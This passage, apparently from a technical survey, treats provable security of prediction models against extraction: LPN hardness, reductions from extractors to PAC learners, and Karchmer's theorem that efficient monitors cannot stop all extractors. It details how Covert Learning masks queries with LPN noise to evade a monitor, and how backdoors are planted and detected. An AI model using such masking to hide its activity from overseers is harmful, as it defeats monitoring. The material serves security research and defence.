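Some worst-case assumptions do imply that learning is hard. Applebaum and colleagues derive this from the existence of a problem that has no efficient algorithm but has a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces someone of a fact and reveals nothing else. For example, learning is hard if computing discrete logarithms is hard in the worst case. This holds even for learners that choose their own queries, over uniformly distributed inputs. A model owner still could not use this result as a defence, because the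 hard functions may depend on the attacker's algorithm and the result provides no way to sample a function that defeats every attacker.

*New Perspectives on the Complexity of Computational Learning* (Xiao, 2009) gives evidence that this gap is hard to close. Xiao constructs an imaginary setting in which every algorithm can call an extra subroutine. With this subroutine, an attacker can invert every efficiently computable function whose code it knows, yet PAC learning is still hard. Both can be true because a PAC learner does not see the code that produces its examples. Most known reductions would still work if every algorithm had such a subroutine, so they cannot turn the worst-case hardness of PAC learning into one-way functions.

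A proof from a worst-case assumption is also only as reliable as that assumption. In 2012, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev based the hardness of ring-LWE, a structured form of learning with errors, on worst-case problems about ideal lattices, which are regular grids of points with additional algebraic structure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argues that attacks on ideal-lattice problems have since become so effective that no expert would now recommend basing security on those problems.

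### Learning problems equivalent to one-way functions

Nanashima proves that one-way functions exist if and only if certain average-case learning tasks are hard. One is predicting a random function's labels slightly better than guessing, using membership queries and uniform inputs. Assuming that one-way functions exist is therefore exactly enough to obtain some class of models that resists even an attacker who chooses every query.

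Nanashima also shows that if NP is easy on average, with algorithms that detect the cases they fail to solve, then an efficient learner exists for every function a small circuit can compute, provided that a small circuit can also sample the inputs. A proof from P ≠ NP that learning is hard for such inputs would therefore have to rule out this form of Heuristica, the world where P ≠ NP but NP is easy on average.

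*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) describes the remaining gap between average-case NP-hardness and one-way functions through a single learning problem. Given random labelled examples, an algorithm must distinguish the case where some program of length s predicts almost all the labels from the case where no program of length up to σ·s does much better than guessing. A larger factor σ makes the cases easier to tell apart, and corresponds to letting a learner output a longer program than necessary.

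The answer depends on a number ℓ, which measures how many bits of help a sampler with unlimited computing power needs for each example, in addition to free random bits. If a completely random function labels uniform inputs, then ℓ = 1, because the sampler needs help only with the one-bit label. Hirahara and Nanashima prove two equivalences for large ℓ:

- When σ is slightly smaller than ℓ, of the form ℓ^(1−o(1)), the problem is hard on average exactly when NP is hard on average.
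- When σ is a suitable constant times ℓ, the problem is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

Pessiland is therefore possible only if the problem changes from hard to easy between these two values of σ. An extractor's copy can be much longer than the owner's model, and the equivalence with one-way functions still holds when σ is polynomially large. NP-hardness is known only for the smaller σ, which leaves the learner little freedom. A non-adaptive reduction that extended this result to the larger σ would again collapse the polynomial hierarchy, under a mild condition on the size of the instances it produces. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest trying adaptive reductions, since learning theorists already use them in boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

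*On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* gives similar equivalences for a problem in which the learner must approximate a function from slightly inaccurate values. If the learner receives the sampler's code, the problem's worst-case hardness on a restricted set of instances is equivalent to the existence of public-key encryption. If the learner can only run the sampler, it is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. These results show that a worst-case assumption can be enough if it concerns the right instances, although they do not let an owner assume less than the existence of one-way functions.

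Another approach starts from equations with random right-hand sides. After a PAC learner is trained on some labelled examples, its output predicts the labels of other examples well if a function in the class produced them, but is right only about half the time if the labels are coin tosses. An efficient learner can therefore be used to recognise random labels. *On Learning vs. Refutation* proves the converse, that an efficient method for recognising random labels yields an efficient PAC learner, so PAC learning is hard exactly when recognising random labels is hard. However, this equivalence concerns worst-case learning, so the owner would still need a distribution of hard models.

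### Learning Parity with Noise

One-way functions are enough to protect models that compute pseudorandom functions, but most owners sell simpler models. Proofs for these models need an assumption about a more specific problem. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is a natural candidate because it concerns very simple functions, is hard on average, and becomes easy with membership queries. Attackers can also use LPN to hide their queries from a monitor.

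In LPN, the secret s is a uniformly random string of n bits, and the noise rate p is a constant between 0 and 1/2. Each sample is a pair (a, b), where a is a uniformly random string of n bits and

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_n s_n + e (mod 2).

The noise bit e is 1 with probability p, independently for each sample. For example, if s = 1011 and a = 1101, the sum without noise is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 0 (mod 2), so b = e. In *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), the assumption is that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers s with constant probability for all sufficiently large n. Cryptographic proofs often use the stronger form in which every such algorithm has only a negligible chance of success.

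For LPN, a random secret is as hard to find as the worst one. Suppose an algorithm can find random secrets, and an attacker has samples for a particular secret s. The attacker picks a random string t and adds a₁t₁ + … + a_n t_n to the label of each sample. The new samples have the secret s + t, which is uniformly random, so the attacker can run the algorithm on them and subtract t from the result to get s. An owner can therefore draw a parity function at random without worrying about choosing an easy one.

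Many proofs need the secret to be hard to find and the labels to look random. For LPN, the two requirements are equivalent. Suppose a test can distinguish LPN samples from samples with random labels. To find the first bit of the secret s, an attacker guesses its value g. For each sample, the attacker tosses a coin, and on heads flips a₁ and adds g to the label b. If the guess is right, the results are still LPN samples with secret s. If it is wrong, the labels become random. The attacker uses the test to tell which case holds, then repeats the procedure for the other bits.

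**Low-noise LPN** uses a noise rate that falls as n grows. In the version that Canetti and Karchmer use for parity functions, each noise bit is 1 with probability 1/√n, and so is each bit of the secret. For n = 10,000, about 1% of labels are wrong and the secret contains about 100 ones. Less noise makes the attacker's task easier, so this version requires a stronger hardness assumption. The assumption also has stronger consequences, since two people can use Canetti and Karchmer's learning algorithm for parities to agree on a secret key over a public channel.

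**Subexponential LPN** is the assumption that LPN remains hard even for attackers that take more than polynomial time, for example 2^(k^c) steps for a k-bit secret and some constant c between 0 and 1. A proof needs this assumption when it embeds a short secret in a much larger problem. Suppose a model has N inputs but contains an LPN secret of only k = (log₂ N)² bits. An attacker that takes N³ steps runs in time polynomial in N, but N³ equals 2^(3√k), which is more than polynomial in k. For N = 2^20, the secret has 400 bits and the attacker takes 2^60 steps. Ordinary LPN hardness does not rule out such an attacker, because it covers only attackers whose running time is polynomial in k.

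### Known attacks on LPN

In a simple attack on LPN, the attacker looks for n samples without noise. The attacker picks n samples, solves them as ordinary linear equations and tests the solution on further samples, since only the correct secret agrees with most of them.

With n = 10,000 and p = 1%, all the chosen samples are noise-free with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2^−145, so the attacker needs about 2^145 attempts. Solving the 10,000 equations in each attempt takes about 10^12 steps by the standard method, which brings the total to more than 10^55 steps. With n = 100 and p = 10%, the same low-noise formula gives an expected 38,000 attempts, which an ordinary computer can finish quickly. A claim that rests on low-noise LPN therefore has to specify n.

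Cryptanalysts have refined this idea into a family of methods called information set decoding. Shiu (2026), in *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise*, describes them as the best known classical attacks and says they take exponential time at the sizes of interest. With constant noise and unlimited samples, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm is asymptotically faster, taking about 2^(n/log n) steps, but this still grows faster than 2^(n^c) for any c below 1. Both the polynomial and the subexponential assumption are therefore consistent with the known attacks.

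Shiu also investigates a quantum attack based on Simon's algorithm, which finds hidden patterns in functions. The attack is unlikely to recover the secret directly, but it produces new LPN samples, and Shiu hopes that enough of them would let an attacker eliminate variables one at a time. This is an idea for future work and does not yet give a faster attack.

The noise bits must be independent. Suppose a service returned samples in pairs and guaranteed that at most one label in each pair was wrong. The two noise bits would then satisfy e₁e₂ = 0. An attacker could replace each noise bit with the label plus the unknown parity, which gives a noise-free quadratic equation in the bits of s. With 1,000 secret bits, there are 499,500 products of two different bits. If the attacker treats each product as a separate unknown, the equations become linear in 500,500 unknowns, and it can solve them given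 enough samples. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) analyses algebraic attacks of this general kind and bounds the running time of one of them. The bound is polynomial when the noise pattern satisfies an equation of fixed degree. An owner who adds errors to the answers therefore cannot cite LPN unless the errors have the distribution it assumes.

Errors that depend on the input do not necessarily make parities harder to learn, even if an adversary chooses them. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) cites a reduction, for uniform inputs, from learning parities with such errors to learning parity with random noise (LPN). Combined with the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, the reduction gives a subexponential attack. It also supports the LPN assumption, because an efficient algorithm for LPN would solve this apparently harder problem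 too.

### The cryptanalytic results of late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly more than polynomial. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), written by a group of cryptographers, attributes the improvement to the algebraic structure of these problems. Anthropic reported no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. At the sizes used in current US standards, the new algorithm needs far more computation than earlier attacks.

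CIRG does not discuss LPN, but the algorithm does not appear to apply to it. LPN uses single bits rather than remainders modulo a large number, and its random inputs lack the structure that the algorithm exploits. Some cryptographers use a variant, ring-LPN, that has algebraic structure, so a proof based on it would need a separate assessment.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to the lattice results. Model owners whose proofs depend on the hardness of RSA or factoring, as Kearns and Valiant's do, cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect those proofs.

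The announcement does not mention LPN either. Little internet traffic depends on LPN, although Shiu links its difficulty to the security of two post-quantum encryption schemes, HQC and Classic McEliece. NIST selected HQC for standardisation in 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not list the standards they meant, so their assurance may not cover HQC. As of 5 December 2026, no published result weakens LPN with independent noise, but every assumption outside the standards remains somewhat uncertain because the methods have been withheld.

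## Writing the reduction

The proof can be short once the owner has chosen a class, a way of drawing a model from it, and a hardness assumption. Karchmer's version combines a complete and sound monitor with a class that is hard on average to PAC-learn. A client that the monitor still serves then gets nothing more useful than random examples, so it cannot copy the model. The argument is an abstract form of the reasoning behind earlier monitors.

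### The premises

The finished claim bounds the chance that an attacker wins the extraction game. A monitor cannot check this directly, because it sees a client's queries but not what the client computes from them. The proof therefore has to start from a property of the queries and derive the bound. Written out in this way, the argument needs four premises:

- *Completeness:* the monitor serves any client whose inputs are independent draws from D.
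- *Detection:* the monitor cuts off any client whose inputs do not resemble independent draws from D. This is the part of soundness that a monitor can enforce.
- *Hardness:* no efficient algorithm that receives random examples of a randomly drawn model can copy it, except with small probability.
- *Simulation:* whatever a client that passes the monitor can compute from its queries and the answers, some efficient algorithm can compute from random examples.

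Simulation is a separate claim from detection, and whether it holds depends on how the extractor produces its queries. It is easy to overlook because it seems to follow from detection.

### Stating the hardness premise

*Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (Karchmer, 2023) defines PAC learning for a model f drawn at random from a distribution μ over the class. For all but a fraction η of models, the learner must output a copy with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of inputs. An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in 1/η and the usual quantities.

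If the soundness condition allows a 1% chance of extraction, the hardness premise must state that no efficient algorithm copies a random model more than 1% of the time for the owner's D. Proving that no PAC learner exists is not enough, because an algorithm that copies 99.9% of models does not meet the definition of a PAC learner when η is 0.0005.

Under Karchmer's definition, boosting can turn an algorithm that predicts labels slightly better than guessing into an accurate learner by retraining it on altered input distributions. This conversion is not available when the input distribution D is fixed, so an owner who assumes that copies with 5% error are hard to find cannot conclude that copies with 40% error are hard to find too.

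The choice of the distribution μ also matters, because a class can be hard to learn for one μ and easy for another. Karchmer shows that hardness proofs in the style of Kearns and Valiant supply a suitable μ, because the encryption scheme's key-generation procedure draws the hard model. Under assumptions about lattices, some two-layer threshold circuits are hard to learn on average. But if the rule that computes the label from a model's description and an input is itself a two-layer circuit of this kind, an efficient learner exists for every μ that a computer can sample. An owner who cited the hardness of two-layer circuits and then drew the model from a family with such a rule would have no protection.

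Owners can use the theorem behind this result to look for weaknesses. Suppose one player holds the model's description and another holds the input, and they exchange c bits before naming the label. If they can always do noticeably better than guessing, there is a learner that runs in time polynomial in 2^c. For the 20-question service, the first player can name the 20 questions with 10 bits each, so c is 200, and a learner that takes 2^200 steps is too slow to be a threat. With n questions, c is about 2(log₂ n)², so 2^c grows faster than any polynomial in n. Karchmer notes that reducing the running time from 2^c to 2^√c would break the conjecture of Blum and colleagues on which the service depends.

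Some independent evidence suggests that models of this shape can be hard to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes public-key cryptosystems from 2010 whose decryption functions depend on only about log n input bits. Under the average-case assumptions behind those systems, no efficient PAC learner exists for functions that depend on so few input bits. A polynomial-size decision tree can compute any such function.

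### Extractors that use random inputs

The simplest extractor collects unlabelled inputs, has the service label them and trains a copy on the results. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, treat this as the standard form of the attack. If the inputs are independent draws from D, the extractor is already a PAC learner, and the reduction has little to do:

1. The learner draws m random examples (x₁, f(x₁)), …, (x_m, f(x_m)).
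2. It runs the extractor, handing it these inputs and labels as if the service had supplied them.
3. It outputs the extractor's copy.

The learner succeeds whenever the extractor does, so the hardness premise bounds the extractor's chance of success. Only the difficulty of learning stops the extractor. Detection could not help, because the extractor's queries come from the model's normal data. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), existing defences all assume that attack queries come from outside that data.

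Even this proof needs an extra step when a monitor uses the model to decide whether to cut a client off, as the decision tree monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues does. The timing of the cut-off then carries information about the model, and the learner cannot reproduce that timing without the model. But with 100,000 queries there are only 100,001 possibilities, including no cut-off. The learner can run the extractor once for each, test the resulting copies on fresh random examples and keep the best.

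This makes the hardness premise stronger. The claim for the 20-question service limits an attacker to 100,000 queries and 10^12 steps. The learner in the reduction takes about 10^17 steps, plus the time to test the candidate copies. A million fresh examples let it choose a copy with at most 6% error whenever one of the candidates has at most 5%. The owner must therefore assume that no learner with 1.1 million random examples and somewhat more than 10^17 steps can reach 6% error more than 1% of the time.

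### Extractors that choose nearly random inputs

An extractor that chooses its own inputs computes its queries from a string of random bits, called its coins, and may use the coins again when it interprets the answers. A PAC learner cannot choose its inputs, so to run the extractor it must supply coins that would have produced the inputs it received. If the extractor adapts its queries to earlier answers, the coins must also be consistent with the labels.

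Sometimes the learner can easily supply coin tosses that match the examples it receives. Suppose honest clients of the 20-question service answer "yes" to each question 75% of the time. An extractor imitates them by tossing two coins for each question and answering "no" only when both land tails. For each "no" on a form it receives, the learner writes down two tails. For each "yes", it picks one of the other three outcomes at random. The tosses it supplies have exactly the same distribution as the extractor's own.

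*Learning with distributional inverters* (Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues, 2021) uses the same step to learn from non-uniform inputs. Suppose a sampler S turns uniform coins r into inputs x = S(r). For each example (x, f(x)), the method finds coins r that S maps to x, then gives the pair (r, f(x)) to an algorithm that learns from uniform inputs. These pairs are ordinary examples of the function f(S(r)). The method works when an efficient algorithm can invert the sampler and the sampler belongs to the class.

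The learner must choose at random from all the coin tosses that fit the examples, because an arbitrary choice could make the extractor fail. Suppose an extractor tosses 20 further coins that do not affect its queries, and gives up if they all land tails, which happens about once in a million runs. An inversion procedure that always sets those 20 coins to tails would return tosses that fit the examples, but the extractor would give up every time. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) calls a function distributionally one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert in this stronger sense, where the inverter must choose at random from all the inputs that fit.

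Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that distributionally one-way functions exist only if ordinary one-way functions do. As *Computational Two-Party Correlation* (2021) states the result, any efficiently computable function either can be transformed into a one-way function or has an efficient inverter for infinitely many input sizes. The inverter returns coins whose joint distribution with the output is within any chosen inverse polynomial of the true one. If one-way functions did not exist, a learner could therefore find suitable coins for any extractor of this kind, at least at those input sizes.

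This does not fix the proof, because the hardness premise already implies that one-way functions exist. So an owner whose class is hard enough to protect a model must also expect some extractors to have coins that no learner can recover. *Average-Case Complexity* describes the same obstacle in another setting, where finding even one fitting string of coins is infeasible if the sampler is a one-way function of its coins.

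An artificial service shows that the missing coins can decide the outcome. Its inputs are the 11 different powers of 2 modulo 23, and its secret s is another number from that list. For an input h, it returns a label F_s(h), where F is a pseudorandom function, together with two numbers modulo 23:

2^y and s·h^y, where y is a fresh random exponent from 0 to 10.

Suppose s = 6. The extractor picks the exponent r = 5 at random and sends 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. The service picks y = 3 and returns 2³ = 8 and 6·9³, which is 4 modulo 23. The extractor computes 8⁵, which equals 9³ modulo 23 because both are 2¹⁵, and gets 16. It then divides 4 by 16 modulo 23 and gets 6, so a single query reveals the secret and lets the extractor compute every label.

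A PAC learner might receive the same input 9 and the same answer, but it does not know that the input came from the exponent 5. With only 11 possible exponents, it could try them all, but this is infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. The two numbers in the answer are an encryption of s under ElGamal, a standard public-key scheme, with the input as the public key. If the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, the learner can't extract anything useful about s from them, and the labels alone look random.

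The extractor's query is exactly uniform, so even a monitor with unlimited computing power has no basis for rejecting it. The model is insecure even though detection and hardness both hold. This example is unrealistic as a commercial model, but it rules out a general proof that random-looking queries and hardness are enough. For a particular class, the owner has to show that every extractor's random coins are recoverable or unnecessary, or restrict the claim to extractors that meet this condition. The owner could avoid the problem by choosing all the inputs itself, but a customer such as a lender wants decisions about its own applicants.

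### How small differences add up

Even when the coins are recoverable, an extractor's queries may only approximate honest ones. The proof measures the gap by statistical distance, another name for total variation distance. The gap matters because the learner applies its inversion procedure to inputs from D, not to queries that the extractor generated, and *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (2021) points out that a good inverter guarantees nothing on an arbitrary distribution. If the extractor succeeds with probability γ, its full list of queries is within distance Δ of random inputs, and the inverter adds an error of at most ξ, the learner succeeds with probability at least

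γ − Δ − ξ.

Suppose the extractor sends 1,000,000 independent queries, each within distance 10^−8 of a draw from D. We can bound Δ by replacing the queries with draws from D one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most 10^−8, so a million replacements change it by at most 0.01. If the inverter is perfect, an extractor that succeeds half the time therefore gives a learner that succeeds at least 49% of the time.

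| Distance per query | Bound on the total distance | Learner's guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 0.01 | 49% |
| 10^−7 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 10^−6 | 1 | None |

At a distance of 10^−6 per query, the bound is trivial, since every distance is at most 1. A more careful calculation for independent queries gives 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 0.63, which is still more than the extractor's success rate of 0.5.

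A learner built from an extractor can succeed much less often than the extractor does. Suppose the developers left a test input in the service that honest clients never send, and the answer to it reveals the whole model. An extractor makes a million queries with ordinary random inputs, but replaces each input with the test input with probability 10^−6. In 63% of runs it sends the test input at least once and obtains the model. A learner with random examples never sees that input, so it may never succeed. If the probability were 10^−8, the extractor would send the test input in only 1% of runs, so if it succeeded half the time, nearly all its successes would have to come from runs with only random inputs.

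In other cases the bound is much too loose. Suppose the only deviation is that the extractor answers "yes" to the first question with probability 0.500001 instead of 0.5. The distance per query is again 10^−6, but a million queries produce only one more "yes" on average, while the count typically varies by about 500 by chance. Relative entropy gives a tighter bound here. It is about 2 × 10^−12 per query and adds up to 2 × 10^−6. By Pinsker's inequality, the statistical distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, or 0.001, so the learner succeeds at least 49.9% of the time. Someone writing a proof should therefore try relative entropy before giving up on a distance of 10^−6.

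Both calculations require independent queries. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues extract a noisy parity function with pairs of inputs that differ in one position. Each input alone is uniform, so the individual distances add up to zero. But two independent 1,000-bit inputs differ in exactly one position with probability about 2^−990, so the distance between such a pair and two independent inputs is almost 1. For dependent queries, the proof must measure how far each new query is from D given everything the extractor has already sent and received, and then add up the average distances.

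### Extractors that look random only to an efficient monitor

An extractor can exploit a real monitor's limited running time. Suppose the extractor uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a 256-bit seed into a million queries of 1,000 bits each. This can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000,000 possible lists of queries, so the statistical distance from random inputs is practically 1 and the bound on the learner's success is useless. But an efficient monitor cannot distinguish these queries from random inputs, because doing so would break the generator.

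The difficulty with the coins is also worse here. In the ElGamal example, coins that fit a random example exist but are hard to find. Here, a random list of examples almost certainly matches no seed, so even a learner with unlimited computing power could not supply the coins.

For some extractors, the proof still works. Suppose the extractor discards its coins after sending its queries and computes its copy from the queries and answers alone. The learner can then run this last computation directly on random examples. If good copies resulted noticeably less often than they do for the extractor, the difference would give a test for recognising the extractor's queries:

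1. Take a list of inputs and label them with the model.
2. Run the extractor's last computation on the labelled inputs.
3. Measure the error of the resulting copy on fresh inputs, and answer "extractor" if it is low.

The owner has the model and could run this test efficiently. If no efficient test can distinguish the queries from random inputs, the learner's probability of success must be at most negligibly lower than the extractor's.

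The condition is stronger than passing a monitor, because a monitor runs only a particular test. For instance, Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor uses one fixed learning algorithm.

The argument fails if the extractor keeps the random coins it used to make its queries. The last computation then needs a secret about the queries, such as which of them the extractor derived from the same hidden input. The monitor does not have this secret, so it cannot run the test. Replacing the queries with random inputs might reduce the extractor's success from nearly 100% to nearly zero without any efficient observer being able to notice. The monitor cannot distinguish the queries from random inputs, but the proof needs this to hold for the extractor too, which knows how it made them.

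This is the step that can fail in a proof that relies on an efficient monitor, and before 2021 the failure would have been easy to miss. Canetti and Karchmer wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, anyone who watched the queries and answers of any earlier query algorithm could learn the function too. Those algorithms kept no useful secret, so an owner who checked the proof only against them would have found no counterexample. The algorithms in Canetti and Karchmer's Covert Learning model do keep such a secret, while their queries look random.

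### Backdoor detection, where learning helps the defender

In model extraction, an efficient learner helps the attacker. In a related security problem, it helps the defender. A backdoor is a change that makes a model give a wrong answer on a secret input, the trigger, while behaving normally almost everywhere else. Christiano and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ITCS conference in 2025, define detection as a game:

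1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a function f from the class.
2. The challenger draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that disagrees with f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender also receives the function's full description, so it can evaluate the function on any input. The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

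Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC-learnable class has an efficient defence, provided ε is small enough. The defender labels random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions on the suspicious input. Suppose the learner reaches 1% error with 2,000 examples, and a backdoored function differs from the original on one input in 10,000. About 82% of samples contain no input where the two differ, so every label in them agrees with the original function. From these samples the learner learns the original and usually predicts its answer at the trigger, which contradicts the backdoored function's answer. Such contradictions are rare when the function is unaltered and the input is ordinary. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, which gives the right verdict for all but a few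 percent of inputs.

A class of functions can have an efficient defence even if no efficient algorithm can learn it, at least when all programs can call a shared random function. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues build such a class from random-looking functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a second function that nearly matches the first, and therefore cannot win. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions give a similar example without the shared random function if one-way functions exist. However, some classes that are hard to learn have no efficient defence. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

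Detection can also be much faster than learning. For decision trees with uniform inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches. Suppose f and f* each have at most 1,000 leaves. If the trigger reached a leaf at depth 20 or less in both trees, the two leaves together would fix at most 40 input bits. The trees would then disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least 2^−40 of all inputs. So if ε is below 2^−40, the trigger must reach a deeper leaf in at least one of the trees. A random input reaches such a leaf in f with probability below 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%, so a deep leaf almost always indicates the backdoored tree.

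A defender could also learn the tree with membership queries, because it can compute the answers itself. It could then check a small decision tree for backdoors with the same algorithm that copies such a tree through an open interface.

The proof from PAC learning to backdoor detection avoids the difficulty with coins because the defender runs the learner on examples the defender has drawn. The learner's guarantee covers every function in the class and every input distribution, so it does not matter how the attacker made the backdoor. A proof of security against extraction has to use the attacker's algorithm as a component, and that algorithm is only guaranteed to work on queries when it has the coins used to generate them.

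## Testing the proof against Covert Learning

A security proof for an efficient monitor needs the simulation premise, which is that some efficient algorithm can compute from random examples whatever a client that passes the monitor can compute. Canetti and Karchmer set out to design learning algorithms for which this premise fails. In their model, Covert Learning, a learner works in full view of an observer and still learns a function that the observer cannot learn. Karchmer used it to argue that, for an important class of models, no efficient monitor can be both complete and sound.

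### Learning in front of an observer

In Canetti and Karchmer's example, a biologist working in an open laboratory tests which molecules bind to a protein, and colleagues see every experiment and its result. The biologist wants to learn the rule for binding without letting the colleagues learn it. In model extraction, the attacker corresponds to the biologist, the prediction service to the experiments, and the monitor to the colleagues.

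A Covert Learning algorithm starts with a class of functions, such as all small decision trees. It sends queries and outputs a function that should do nearly as well as the best one in the class. The algorithm needs two properties:

- *Completeness:* with probability at least 1 − δ, the output's error is at most c·opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any function in the class and c is a constant.
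- *Privacy:* an efficient algorithm called a simulator receives random examples and the number of queries, and writes a transcript of queries and answers. No efficient observer can distinguish this transcript from the learner's real one with more than negligible advantage.

We can call the learner's success "accuracy", to keep it apart from the completeness of a defence, which concerns service to honest clients.

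The privacy guarantee depends on the simulator, which produces its transcript from random examples alone. If an observer could extract something useful from the real transcript but not from the simulated one, it could tell the two apart, which the guarantee rules out. The observer therefore learns nothing useful from the real transcript that it couldn't have learned from random examples.

The definition also lets the observer choose the function before the queries begin, so the transcript must look ordinary even to someone who knows the whole function, as a model's owner does. The simulator does not receive the learner's choice of class, so the transcript also hides what the learner is looking for. An attacker who wanted to know only how a lender's model uses a dozen employment questions would send queries that do not single out those questions.

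If an efficient algorithm can learn the function from random examples, Covert Learning is trivial. The learner sends random inputs, the simulator outputs its examples, and the observer can learn the function too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the function even with membership queries, no covert learner exists. Covert Learning is therefore interesting only for classes that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn with queries, which are the classes where a monitor could make a difference.

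### Hiding queries behind noise

The simplest theorem concerns noisy parities. The model holds a secret string k of n bits, each of which is 1 with probability 1/√n. For each input, the service computes the parity of the input bits in the positions where k has a 1, and gives the wrong answer with probability 1/√n. Canetti and Karchmer prove that if low-noise LPN is hard, a covert learner can recover k in polynomial time. They need no further assumption, because the hardness of low-noise LPN also stops an observer from learning k from random examples.

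An attacker who does not hide can find k by querying pairs of inputs that differ in one position, but any monitor could spot those pairs. The covert learner adds a mask bitwise to each intended query. The masks are LPN samples, so they look random to anyone who does not know the secret string used to make them. A random string plus any fixed string is still random, so the masked queries look random too.

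The learner can still use the answers because the parity of a sum of strings is the sum of their parities. It knows how it made the mask, so it can cancel most of the mask's effect on the answer, but not the effect of the mask's noise, which hides the query.

With n = 10,000, the noise in a mask has about 100 ones, and so does k. On average they share one position. If the number of shared positions is even, which happens about 57% of the time, the noise doesn't affect the answer. The service's own errors interfere in a similar way, and with both sources of error a corrected answer is right about 50.9% of the time. Canetti and Karchmer's general bound is 50.1%. Any fixed advantage over one half is enough, since the learner can repeat each question and take a majority vote.

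By the same calculation, an attacker who hides needs about 1.4 billion queries to recover all 10,000 bits with 99% confidence, while one with no need to hide could do it with about 180,000.

The proof of privacy replaces the real transcript in two steps. It first replaces the masked queries with truly random strings, and anyone who noticed this change could solve LPN. It then replaces the answers with coin tosses. An outside observer cannot detect this change either, because random inputs with their noisy parities are LPN samples.

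The model's owner would notice the second change immediately, because coin tosses disagree with the parity half the time. This does not help a monitor, because honest clients and covert learners both receive the model's real answers. The monitor has to tell them apart by their queries alone, and masked queries look random even to someone who knows k.

### Covert Learning of decision trees

Canetti and Karchmer state a similar theorem for decision trees of polynomial size. If subexponential LPN holds, a covert learner with uniform inputs can approximate any function with an error of at most four times that of the best small tree, plus ε. When the owner's model is itself a small tree, the best tree has no error, so the copy's error is at most ε. The copy is the sign of a weighted sum of parities, like the output of the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm, rather than a tree.

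The theorem assumes that LPN with an ℓ-bit secret resists attacks that take somewhat more than 2^(c√ℓ) steps, for every constant c. The assumption has to be subexponential because, for inputs of n bits, the secret behind a mask is effectively only about (log₂ n)² bits long. Canetti and Karchmer suggest the family that contains the 20-question service as a hard class on which to use their algorithm.

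However, the September 2021 revision's proof of accuracy for trees has a gap. The printed algorithm corrects each answer by multiplying it by +1 or −1. To choose the sign, it draws a fresh random string and takes its parity over the positions where the mask's secret has a 1. The secret always contains at least one 1, so both signs are equally likely and their average is zero, but the proof uses a positive lower bound for this average. Multiplying an answer by such a sign destroys all the information in it, so the algorithm as printed cannot copy a tree.

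Checking whether a PAC learner could supply the extractor's coins leads to the same conclusion. The printed algorithm draws a fresh random matrix for each mask, which makes the queries truly uniform and independent, except with negligible probability. A PAC learner could then take random examples, easily find coins that would have produced them, and run the algorithm with those coins. If the algorithm worked, the learner could use it to learn small trees from uniformly random examples, which Canetti and Karchmer say would be a massive breakthrough in learning theory.

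The gap does not affect the theorem for noisy parities, whose algorithm uses the same random inputs in its queries and its masks. Trees may still have a covert learner, but anyone who relies on the tree theorem needs a corrected algorithm.

### Karchmer's impossibility theorem

Karchmer proves that, under the subexponential LPN assumption, no efficient observational defence is both complete and sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute. Completeness here requires only that the monitor serve clients whose inputs are independent random draws. The proof starts from a covert learner and shows that a monitor that stopped it while still serving honest clients would break LPN.

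Suppose an honest client sends m independent uniform inputs, and the monitor answers all of them with probability at least 1 − α. A covert learner also sends m queries, all of which it has chosen before seeing any answers. If it receives every answer, it produces a good copy with probability at least 1 − δ. Let p be the probability that the monitor answers all its queries. The monitor then supplies a test that tells LPN masks from random strings:

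1. The test draws a model f by the owner's public procedure. It receives a list of strings, which are either LPN masks or truly random.
2. It adds to these strings the inputs that the covert learner wants to ask about.
3. It runs the monitor on the resulting queries and answers them with f.
4. If the monitor cuts the client off, the test answers "masks"; otherwise it answers "random".

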